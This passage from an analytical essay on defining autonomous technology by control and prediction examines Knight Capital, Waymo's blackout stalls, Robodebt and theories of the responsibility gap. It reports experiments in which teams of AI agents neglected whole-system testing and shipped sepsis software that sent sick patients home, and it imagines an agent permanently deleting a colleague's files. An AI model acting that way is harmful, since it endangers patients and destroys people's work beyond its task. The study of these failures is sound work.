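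Asking a model how it reached an answer is no substitute for examining its internal computation. When Lindsey and colleagues had a model add 36 and 59, they found that it estimated the rough size of the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, rather than the method it had used.

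Two judges can therefore grade traceability much as they grade control. They can ask what share of outcomes an investigator can explain, how long each explanation takes, and whether changing the supposed cause changes the result. They should ask about the human causes separately, because a log of who installed the dairy's program, who set its limits and who was on duty can be complete even if nobody understands the program.

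A technology can still meet the outcome definition when people have a good explanation of its behaviour, because the definition depends on control and prediction. If the dairy's engineers learn on Tuesday exactly why the program opened the wrong valve on Monday, the milk is still spoilt. The explanation changes whether the program counts as autonomous only if they use it to predict the next fault or to give the operator more time to respond.

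## Trying the definition on three cases outside war

On the morning of 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a program that followed ordinary written rules and learned nothing. Few people would call such a program autonomous, so it is a hard test for the outcome definition. Two newer cases test the definition in other ways: driverless taxis that blocked streets during a power cut, and teams of AI agents that wrote medical software. As at the dairy, a judge would have to ask which outcome matters, who was supposed to control it, and how much time they had.

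### Knight Capital's order router

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in close detail. It is a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, and Knight accepted it without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send those to the exchanges. The program still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once an order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg.

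In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the signal that switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and no second person checked. When the market opened on 1 August, the signal started Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending orders because nothing counted the shares it had already bought or sold. It made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own.

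People could have predicted this, because every step followed from the code. Anyone who had tried a test order on the eighth server could have seen that it didn't stop sending orders. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed that one server had been missed. Knight also had a warning the previous October, when another of its systems traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight repaired that system without asking whether the others needed similar safeguards.

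Starting at 8:01 a.m. that day, Knight's computers sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that named SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The market opened at 9:30, so anyone who read the first e-mail when it arrived would have had 89 minutes to find the fault before it did any harm.

If the loss is spread evenly over the 45 minutes after 9:30, it comes to about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, stopping the router after twenty minutes would have saved about $256 million, and stopping it after five would have saved about $409 million.

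The true savings would probably have been larger, because the damage seems to have sped up. While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and more orders then triggered Power Peg on those servers too. A larger unwanted holding is also harder to sell without pushing the price down, so the last million shares probably cost Knight more than the first million.

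Faster detection alone would not have been enough. Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened. But that account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. They spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause while the router stayed connected. To keep the loss below about $100 million, they would have had to disconnect it within roughly ten minutes. They took 45, so the control margin was minus 35 minutes.

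No human would have been fast enough to meet the stricter goal of keeping the account within the $2 million limit Knight had set, because the unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. Only an automatic stop could have enforced the limit, and Knight had not connected the limit to one.

Whether the router was autonomous under the outcome definition therefore depends on the moment. The evening before, a technician could have prevented the unwanted trades by comparing eight servers, so the outcome was easy to control. At 9:30, nobody could have prevented the first of those trades, but staff could have avoided most of the loss by promptly disconnecting the router. Outsiders had no control at any point. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than ten percent while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, and an investor buying one of them could neither foresee nor stop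 this.

The rival definitions give simpler answers, but most of them exclude the router despite the danger it posed. It was autonomous under the operational definition, and would rank high on most scales of autonomy, because it sent orders without anyone approving them. It was not autonomous under the adaptive definition, because it kept repeating one procedure in a situation that nobody had anticipated. It also didn't learn, and it had no understanding of the world with which to direct itself, so a rule based on adaptation, learning or self-direction would not have covered it.

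The SEC could explain the disaster afterwards, down to the server that the technician missed, but the people present could not stop it in time.

### Waymo's taxis in the San Francisco blackout

Unlike Knight's router, which kept running because nobody stopped it, Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco stood still at least partly because they were waiting for a person to tell them to proceed.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Fortune (2025) described Waymo cars stopping at unlit traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of the junction.

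Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to cross, and waits for the answer. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a statement from a few days later, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a spike in these requests had created a backlog that delayed the answers and added to the congestion.

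The first lights failed around noon, according to a filing by Waymo (2026) to its regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, and the company reported no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, and at about 5:55 Waymo suspended the service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96% of these the car eventually drove on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote in a summary that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which seems to mistake the number of stops for the number of cars.

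### Did human confirmation cause the jam?

A confirmation step could fail suddenly when requests arrive faster than people can answer them. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Suppose each worker can answer two requests a minute, or 140 in all. If the cars send 130 requests a minute, nearly every car gets a quick answer. If they send 150, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one will take more than two minutes to be answered. In this invented example, a 15% rise in requests leaves cars blocking the street while they wait.

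Waymo also stressed that its connection is fast, with a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for workers in the United States. But a fast connection doesn't shorten the time a car spends in a queue waiting for a free worker.

The cars may have made the queue worse by blocking one another. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that clearing such a jam could require freeing particular cars first. This may be hard if the remote workers treat each car as a separate case. A judge who examined only one Waymo car would not find this problem.

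The main evidence that confirmation was the bottleneck is still Waymo's own account, which suits the company because a staff shortage is less embarrassing than driving software that cannot handle traffic lights that are out. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first refused to release the number of stops, treating it as confidential. The company published the total three weeks later but did not say how many requests came in or how long each one waited. It also said that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

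The backlog of requests can't explain one earlier blockage, which San Francisco's emergency services described in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, had to move a Waymo car that was in the way. The car may have stopped because of the emergency itself.

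Waymo's fixes support its account. Its staff now receive an alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and they can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send requests less often. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that the cause was an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. The confirmation requests were probably the main bottleneck after 5 p.m., though not the only cause of the blockages that day.

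People were also a bottleneck on the telephone line that Waymo runs for police, firefighters and ambulance crews. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes, most of it spent on hold, according to the SFMTA. One call lasted 53 minutes. A disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14. City staff called the line at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

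### What Waymo could have foreseen and stopped

Waymo knew how many cars and remote workers it had, so it could have worked out in advance roughly when a queue would form, though nobody could have predicted the date of the fire or the junctions where cars would stop. A large power cut is also not very surprising in a city that plans for earthquakes. Waymo acknowledged that it had set up the confirmation procedure in its early days, and that the procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. The telephone line had already failed once, on 8 June 2025, when city dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in all and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor.

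Later events make it even harder for the company to claim it was surprised. Waymo cars added to gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked for statewide standards for driverless cars during emergencies and major events, according to *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). In November, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that several cars had caused traffic jams on flooded streets during a storm. A system for marking blackouts doesn't help much with floods, and the SEC had criticised Knight for the same habit of preventing only the exact problem that had just occurred.

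Stopping the outcome was harder for Waymo than it would have been for Knight. Knight could have prevented further damage by disconnecting a router, but a taxi that has stopped can still block an ambulance. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., yet most of the reports that reached the city came between 6 and 8 p.m., because the cars already out still had to get off the streets. To prevent the jam, the company would have had to start recalling cars from the area in the afternoon, while they were still driving normally.

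Whether the outcome was hard to control depends on which people we consider. Waymo's managers could have controlled it at two in the afternoon, but the ambulance crew at 5:28 had hardly any control because they depended on a telephone queue. Emergency workers can sometimes take over a car and drive it away, but they can't treat patients while they do so. The city recorded at least four such cases that day, while Waymo knew of two.

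It also changes with the outcome. The confirmation step gives people more control over whether a car crosses a dark junction when it shouldn't, because the car waits until someone has looked. But it gives them less control over whether cars block the street. Waymo's repair has the opposite effects. The cars now make more decisions alone, so they are more autonomous under the operational definition, but the company has a better chance of keeping the streets clear.

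The rival definitions capture little of this. The cars were at SAE level 4 both at noon and in the jam, and they scored high on mobility even while they blocked a junction. Under the operational definition, a car waiting for a human answer is less autonomous than one that is driving, so the cars were least autonomous when they were causing the most trouble. The adaptive definition gives no clear answer. Waymo's engineers had anticipated dark traffic lights, so the 7,000 crossings don't prove that the cars can adapt. When the unanticipated surge came, the cars kept waiting.

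### Teams of AI agents

Knight's router and Waymo's cars failed while the public was exposed to them. In the third case, researchers set up the failure on purpose, and nobody was hurt. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI agents that behave well alone also behave well in a team.

The agents' main task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of the sepsis cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient on average.

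Nobody could meet both goals. Each treatment adds $3,500 to the cost of a discharge, so a budget of $1,000 per patient pays for only 14 treatments among 100 patients. Even a perfect program would then miss half of the 28 sepsis cases, and catching 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose which goal to give up, and the researchers compared the choices of a single agent with those of a team.

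The basic team had one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The manager divided the work into eight parts, one for each programmer, and the programmers could not message each other. The researchers ran each arrangement about thirty times for each of five models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did, which means missing about 16 more of 28 sick patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

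Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for when bystanders each leave it to someone else to help. Here the term describes only how the agents behaved, not who should answer for a death. Agents in teams ran the complete program on real records less often, so they were less likely to notice that it was sending sick patients home. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix it, since the fault often lay outside their assigned part.

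The figures fit this explanation well on the sepsis task. Across all five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, seen the harm and tried to repair it, the difference fell to about four points. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers assigned the team structures at random but could only observe the testing and repairs. They also relied on another AI model to label this behaviour from the agents' transcripts.

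The explanation was much weaker on a second task, in which agents built a program to recommend news articles, with the goals of avoiding misinformation and attracting views. Most of the models had a gap of 12 to 17 points, but the same three behaviours accounted for only about 16% of the overall difference between single agents and teams.

Several remedies that a manager might try first did not work reliably. The researchers had agents review one another's work, then review it specifically for safety. They also told every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. None of this closed the gap on the sepsis task. A group chat helped only some models.

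Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better. That agent was responsible for the whole program and could change any file, including other agents' work. The most reliable remedy combined the safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The document seems to have made the agents more cautious without making them do more testing, so the two measures helped in different ways. Together they brought the sepsis teams up to the single agents' level on every model. On the news task, the teams came within a few points of the single agents, except with Opus 4.6, where they stayed about eight points short.

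A lower safety score may partly reflect a different balance between safety and cost. A program that treated every patient would have a perfect safety score but very high costs. The study also covers only Anthropic's models, and two of its four authors work for Anthropic.

Testing a single agent would not have been enough to predict the teams' choices. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on the sepsis task and the smallest, about three points, on the news task, so even testing a Mythos team on one task would have misled anyone planning to use it on the other. But the finished program was easy to check, because a hospital could run it on a hundred old records and count the sepsis patients it missed.

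That check also gives the hospital control, because the program can't discharge anyone until it is installed. If the hospital tests the program and has a doctor review each discharge before the patient leaves, the outcome isn't hard to predict or stop. If it installs whatever the agents deliver and lets the program discharge patients overnight, a patient may be dying at home before any doctor looks at the record. The software could be identical in both cases, as with the two housing offices.

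Agents that work for different people raise another difficulty, because no one person is in charge of the result. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinating agent with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one simulation, researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents that could message one another achieved 30%. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Each user could instruct or stop one agent but had little control over the shared budget, much as a Skolt herder could stop his own snowmobile but not the change in the herds.

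In another of their simulations, agents placed a shared food order or made a group booking, and one user had a special request. Another agent nearly always sent the request to the agent making the purchase, but that agent had the message in view when it bought only about half to two-thirds of the time. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a block on buying until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of the reruns honoured the request, compared with 46% without the block. In terms of the control margin, the block gave the agent time to notice the request before buying.

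Under most of the rival definitions, the agent teams are autonomous. They finished a long task without human intervention, they worked out their own solutions, and their users were at most observers on the scale of Feng and colleagues. Of the three cases, they are the best candidates for self-direction, though people would dispute whether they understand sepsis. Only a test based on learning in use would exclude them, because the models did not change during the task.

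### How the verdict shifts within each case

In each case, a judge applying the outcome definition can reach opposite verdicts from the same facts. The hospital rows assume that someone puts a team's sepsis program into use.

| Case | Outcome | People | Moment | Hard to control or predict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Unwanted trades reach the market | Technicians | The evening before | No: they could compare eight servers |
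| Knight | Unwanted trades reach the market | Staff on duty | 9:30 a.m. | Yes: the first trades happen before anyone can react |
| Knight | The loss passes $100 million | Staff on duty | 9:30 a.m. | Probably not: they have about ten minutes to disconnect |
| Waymo | Cars block the streets | Managers | Early afternoon | No: they can recall cars that are still moving |
| Waymo | An ambulance arrives late | Ambulance crew | 5:28 p.m. | Yes: they depend on a telephone queue |
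| Waymo | A car crosses a dark junction unsafely | Remote workers | When the car asks | No: the car waits for an answer |
| Agent team | The program misses sepsis cases | Hospital | Before installation | No: it can test the program on old records |
| Agent team | A patient with sepsis goes home | Doctors | After an unreviewed discharge | Yes: they may find out too late |

Choosing the moment at which to judge control causes the most trouble. Almost every technology is controllable if judged early enough, because somebody could have checked something, but none is if judged late enough. Lawyers for Knight and lawyers for its customers would each find a row in the table that supported their case.

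To decide whether a technology needs extra safeguards, a drafter should judge it from the moment a failure starts, with the staff and equipment in place at the time. Reasonable effort covers only what people could still do from that moment on. At Knight, reasonable effort after 9:30 includes disconnecting the router but not the retest that Knight left out in 2005.

Under this definition, a company that neglects its safeguards makes its technology more autonomous, so calling the technology autonomous must never excuse the company. If the label brings extra duties, a company gains nothing by removing its own stop switch. Whether neglect makes someone responsible for the harm is a separate question.

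### A simple program on the list and a learning system off it

Knight's router is autonomous by this standard, at least for the outcome of unwanted trades, although it is ordinary code with an old fault. A sepsis program written by nine AI agents is not autonomous if a hospital tests it and a doctor reviews its decisions. Many engineers will think this is backwards, because they use "autonomous" to describe what a machine can do, and the agents can do far more than the router.

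This is the right result for a rule about harm. The router lost hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour without any intelligence, whereas a doctor can catch the sepsis program's mistakes before the patient leaves. A regulator with enough inspectors for only one of the two should send them to the broker. If Knight had connected its $2 million limit to an automatic stop, the router would not have been autonomous with respect to ruinous losses.

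The more serious objection is that the learning system may be taken off the list too easily. A hospital's test covers only the program and arrangement it tested. Dividing a model's work among nine agents can change the result, which is another reason to give measurements an expiry date. An expiry date would also have helped at Knight, where the old function did no harm until someone reused its signal.

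Supervision also has to work when demand is unusually high. A doctor who reviews twenty discharges on a quiet night may have two hundred during an epidemic, so either the patients wait or the doctor approves discharges without reading them. Waymo's remote workers usually answered promptly, so an inspector who visited on an ordinary Saturday would have found the fleet well supervised. Before the judges take a system off the list because people supervise it, they should test those people with the largest number of simultaneous requests they are likely to get.

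## Deciding who is responsible for the outcome

If Knight's router was autonomous because its staff had a hard time stopping it, someone still has to decide who should answer for the $460 million loss. A drafter who copies Surber's wording may already have decided this. She reports that "autonomous" can describe a result for which a human "cannot or does not want to bear responsibility". That phrase covers people who cannot fairly bear responsibility, and so have a defence, along with people who merely don't want to and may have only an excuse.

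"Responsible" can also mean being to blame for an outcome, having to explain it, having to pay for it, or having to prevent it from happening again. These can fall on different people, but arguments about machines often treat them as one thing. When a storm blows a tile off a roof and through a neighbour's windscreen, the owner of the house may have to pay for the glass, explain when she last checked the roof and fix it before the next storm, even if nobody thinks she did anything wrong.

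### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias made the best-known argument that people sometimes *cannot* bear responsibility. He began with how people divide responsibility for ordinary objects. If someone burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, because everyone knows what a candle does. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user could not have expected it. An operating manual divides responsibility for a complicated machine in the same way, because the operator can learn from it what the machine will do and so control it.

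Matthias thought that machines that learn while in use upset this arrangement. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and having alternatives to choose from.
2. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control everything it does.
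3. People often can't supervise such a machine, because it is too fast, because it has information they lack, or because no expert is available where it works.
4. Society will not give these machines up, since simpler ones cannot do the same work.
5. Therefore people will face more and more harms for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

One of his examples is a set of lifts in an office tower that learns the building's traffic patterns. If a week-long conference is held on the 34th floor, the lifts should start waiting there, but they can discover this only by trial and error. A programmer therefore could not remove all the errors without also stopping the lifts from learning. One day the lifts strand an executive for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lifts had changed their own settings since the sale.

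Matthias accepts that harm with nobody to blame is not new. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole because radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, nobody blames her, and society bears the loss. He worried that such cases would become more common and start to happen in hospitals and homes.

The argument's weak point is its inference that makers lack enough control over a machine if they can't predict everything it does. Matthias considers the reply that makers can predict a learning machine's errors statistically, and dismisses it because a statistic doesn't guarantee that any particular machine will work. But we often hold people responsible for harms that they can predict only as a rate. Suppose a clinic uses a program that wrongly reports cancer in 2% of healthy patients, or about twenty in every 1,000. The manager can't predict which twenty, but she can arrange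 a second test before anyone has surgery, and she is to blame if she doesn't.

### Answering for the decision to use it

The most common reply to Matthias is that people are responsible for choosing to use something they cannot control. Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, apply this reply to one of Matthias's own examples. A robot dog teaches itself to gallop because galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a child. They argue that designers who gave the dog the goal of saving power and the ability to gallop should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles. In their view, releasing a robot that can hurt people is a human act, and the people who release it are responsible for the consequences.

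This works well for the dog, because anyone can foresee that a running toy may hit a toddler, but less well for a harm that careful designers tested for and did not find. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning, but he calls this a different point. He is right that being responsible for selling a risky machine is different from being responsible for a particular accident. He also suggests that the manufacturer may have had no safer system to sell. That is hard to believe for lifts, since a building can run them on a fixed program and accept longer waits. It is more plausible for his cancer program, which he imagines being used in remote areas with no specialist. The alternative there may be no diagnosis at all, so using the program may be the right decision even though it will sometimes be wrong.

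In that case somebody can still have to pay for a false alarm, even though nobody may deserve blame for it. Under what lawyers call strict liability, a person or company owes compensation for a harm without having been at fault. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that strict liability requires only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm, whereas criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act otherwise. Matthias mentions insurance and taxation as ways to spread the cost of accidents, but he mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together. Separating them makes the gap much smaller, because the injured child's parents can have the medical bills paid and the galloping stopped without anyone being found at fault.

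Compensation isn't always enough, because the family of someone killed by a weapon may want a trial more than money. But it can help victims even when there is a gap in blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a book chapter on the same topic, goes further and argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a gap, and that a gap is not necessarily a problem.

The Irish Times (2023) reported Matthias's later view that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. This complaint is about people who could answer for what they do but avoid it.

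### Meaningful human control

Some philosophers would rather prevent the responsibility gap than argue about who is responsible when it occurs. Campaigners and diplomats in the debate about autonomous weapons had called for "meaningful human control" without saying exactly what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control, adapted from a theory about when people are responsible for their own actions.

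Their *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave good results, but only because most of the wolves had snow behind them, and it would label a husky in the snow as a wolf. Because the program was tracking the wrong property, its success in testing was no evidence that it would do what its users wanted elsewhere.

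The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person to account for its effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to drive any better when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink, knowing that he would drive.

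A gap in responsibility appears when one person understands what a system can do and another accepts responsibility for using it. Suppose programmers know that a weapon confuses tractors with tanks, but assume that the army is responsible for its use. The commander accepts that responsibility, but thinks the weapon can tell tractors from tanks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that training the commander matters as much as writing rules about her liability, since a legal duty doesn't teach her what the weapon can do.

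This idea of control differs from the one in the outcome definition, as the time-locked bank vault shows. Nobody can open the vault before morning, so it is hard to control. Yet the manager understands the lock, set it for a good reason and accepts responsibility for it, so on an ordinary night the vault is plausibly under meaningful human control. If a cleaner is trapped inside, the vault is no longer under such control, because the lock cannot respond to the need to free the cleaner.

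A system can be under meaningful human control and still behave badly. For example, a commander who wants to win quickly may deliberately use a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that her use of it meets both conditions for control, since the weapon follows her reasons and she knows what it does. Whether a system meets the tracking condition therefore depends heavily on whose reasons count, and they leave society to settle that in each setting. Their account is more useful for ensuring that someone can answer for a system than for deciding how the system should behave.

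### "Autonomy" as an excuse

Surber fears that people will use "autonomy" as an excuse to avoid responsibility they could bear. If an army says that an autonomous system selected the target, listeners may stop asking who chose the system.

Johnson and Verdicchio explain that computer scientists call a program autonomous if it selects its actions while running, based on the data it receives, without asking anyone. Other people associate the word with human freedom and imagine a machine with interests of its own. Johnson and Verdicchio give the example of a program that buys shares in the best company on the market. If two companies tie, the program could ask its user to choose, or it could take the first in alphabetical order. Engineers would call the second version more autonomous, although a designer chose the alphabetical rule.

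They use the term "sociotechnical blindness" for the failure to notice the people who paid for a system, chose its goals, connected it to other equipment and decided where to use it. To correct this, they distinguish a "computational artefact", which is the program or robot, from an "AI system", which is the artefact together with the people and institutions that make it useful. This distinction resembles the choice to apply "autonomous" to a process rather than a device.

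Their argument is more convincing about who is involved than about how much those people can foresee. They say a machine's unpredictability is limited because its program and moving parts restrict what it can do. A robot vacuum cleaner may go to any corner of a room, but it will not fly. An AI agent that can run code and use the internet has far fewer such limits. Its owner can predict much less about what it might do from a list of its tools, although the list still shows who gave it those tools.

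### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme tests the "does not want to" half of Surber's clause, because it did enormous harm with a very simple calculation. From 2015, the government used the scheme to recover supposed overpayments of social security. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of the overview from the official inquiry's final report, which sets out how the scheme worked and who knew what.

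By law, a person's benefit depended on what she earned in each fortnight. The scheme instead took the earnings her employer had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and divided them evenly among the fortnights. If the average was higher than her benefit allowed, and she had not supplied evidence to the contrary, the system recorded a debt. This method assumed steady earnings. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that this is especially unlikely for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

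Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year. She then stops work to study, earns nothing and claims a benefit for the remaining thirteen fortnights. She reports all this correctly and owes nothing. Averaging spreads her $13,000 over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned $500 in each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above $150, the system finds an overpayment of $175 a fortnight, or $2,275 in all. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, which brings her false debt to $2,502.50. (The wages and benefit rules in this example are invented, but the averaging and the penalty are real.)

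Before Robodebt, officers checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand and asked employers for details where necessary. Robodebt was meant to review 866,857 cases with as little human work as possible. Its designers left the compliance section's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. Debt notices did not explain how the debts were calculated.

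Officials could predict the result. In late 2014 the social services department's lawyers warned that averaging might be unlawful. Trials in 2015 showed that only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could expect most cases to end in automatic averaging. They could also stop the scheme. The commission found that by early 2017 the scheme was clearly unfair and probably illegal, and that the government should then have abandoned or drastically revised it. Ministers and departments defended it instead. Tribunals set aside debts because an average could not prove them, but the department corrected only those cases and carried on with the rest. In 2018 a law firm also advised in a draft that averaging was impermissible, but nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it.

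In November 2019 a minister announced that the government would no longer raise debts from averages alone. By then, officials had had almost three years to stop the scheme after its faults became obvious. The government later repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

Robodebt was autonomous under the operational definition in the many cases where no officer took part. It was not autonomous under the outcome definition in the hands of the officials who ran it, because they could foresee the false debts and stop sending the letters. If unwillingness to bear responsibility were enough to make a technology autonomous, Robodebt would have been autonomous until ministers stopped defending it. That result is as odd as the one for the landlord's spreadsheet.

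Responsibility was hard to assign even though no learning machine came between these people and the harm. As with the programmers and the commander, the people with the knowledge were not the ones with the authority. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. Within two weeks the proposal for cabinet said that it needed none, and did not mention averaging. Later ministers could say that nobody had shown them the legal advice. The commission did not accept this as an excuse. The Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* quotes its finding that one of them, Christian Porter, "could not rationally have been satisfied of the legality of the scheme" and should at least have asked for any advice the department had. The tracing condition does not excuse them either, because it covers people who are in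 a position to understand a system, whether or not they try to.

Several of the 57 recommendations made by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would make it harder for knowledge and authority to separate again. Proposals to cabinet would include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation. The social services department would finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why it had not, and disciplinary findings could be made against former heads of agencies. Terry Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, thinks the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper structural reasons for such disasters. His opinion carries some weight because a tribunal member had relied on his criticism of averaging in a decision against the government.

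### Why responsibility should stay out of the definition

Even the "cannot" half of the clause makes the definition circular. Suppose a delivery company's drone injures a cyclist. The company's lawyer argues that the company isn't responsible, because the drone is autonomous and nobody can bear responsibility for what an autonomous technology does. If she means only that the drone flies itself, her conclusion doesn't follow. If she means "autonomous" as the definition has it, she must prove that nobody can bear responsibility before she can call the drone autonomous, and that is what the court has to decide.

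The clause would also defeat any rule that relied on it. A law might require every operator of an autonomous technology to fit a stop switch. Suppose the company left the switch out and a court held it responsible for the cyclist's injuries. Under the clause, the drone would not be autonomous, because somebody could bear responsibility, and so the law would never have required the company to fit the switch.

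The solution is to define autonomy only by control and prediction, as the working outcome definition does, and then decide who is responsible. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, take a similar approach to American rules on weapons and cars. They set aside the vague word "autonomy" and ask what control people have, either directly, by overriding the machine, or indirectly, by having reasons to trust how it will perform.

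Classifying a technology and deciding who is responsible for its outcome require looking at different periods. To classify Knight's router, a judge looks at what the staff could do from 9:30 a.m. onwards. To decide who is responsible for the loss, she also has to consider the retest that Knight skipped in 2005 and the server that the technician missed. Someone who had no control when the harm occurred may have had plenty earlier, when the decisions that led to it were being made. The judge can then ask separately who deserves blame, who owes an explanation, who should pay and who must prevent it from happening again.

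Surber would probably object to this repair, because a definition based on how many seconds people have to intervene and whether they can stop the system doesn't lead anyone to ask, as she does, why people would want less room for responsible human action. It also leaves out Robodebt, where people had control but refused to answer for how they used it. A government that wants to prevent another Robodebt therefore needs rules on all automated decisions, whether or not they count as autonomous. These drawbacks seem acceptable, because a definition that included every evasion of responsibility would depend on how the people in charge behaved when someone complained.

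### Who answers for an AI agent

AI agents make it harder to look back in this way, because more parties share the decisions. Suppose an employee asks an agent to tidy a shared folder, and it permanently deletes a colleague's work. The employee chose the task, the agent chose the method, the employer gave the agent access to the folder, and the developer built it to delete files without asking. In programming sessions that Anthropic studied, users and the model divided decisions about task and method similarly.

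The employee is to blame if she knew that the agent might delete files and didn't care. If she had never used it before, it makes more sense to blame the employer, who could have restricted its access, and the developer, who could have added a way to undo deletions. Requiring her to approve each action would not necessarily shift the blame to her. An American delegation to the weapons talks, quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, observed that an operator who approves strikes by reflex exercises little if any judgment. In 2025, Feng and colleagues found the same weakness in their "approver" level of autonomy. If the employee has to approve four hundred deletions in an afternoon, her clicks are poor evidence that she understood any of them, though a developer could still use them to blame her.

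Research also changes what people can foresee. Before Srinivasan and colleagues published their 2026 experiments on medical software, a hospital might have claimed it had no reason to expect a team of agents to miss more sepsis cases than a single agent. That claim is weaker now, at least for the kinds of team they tested. Naming one agent as safety lead helped in those experiments, but it only assigned work. An agent cannot pay compensation or lose a medical licence, so the hospital still needs a person who accepts responsibility for the program.

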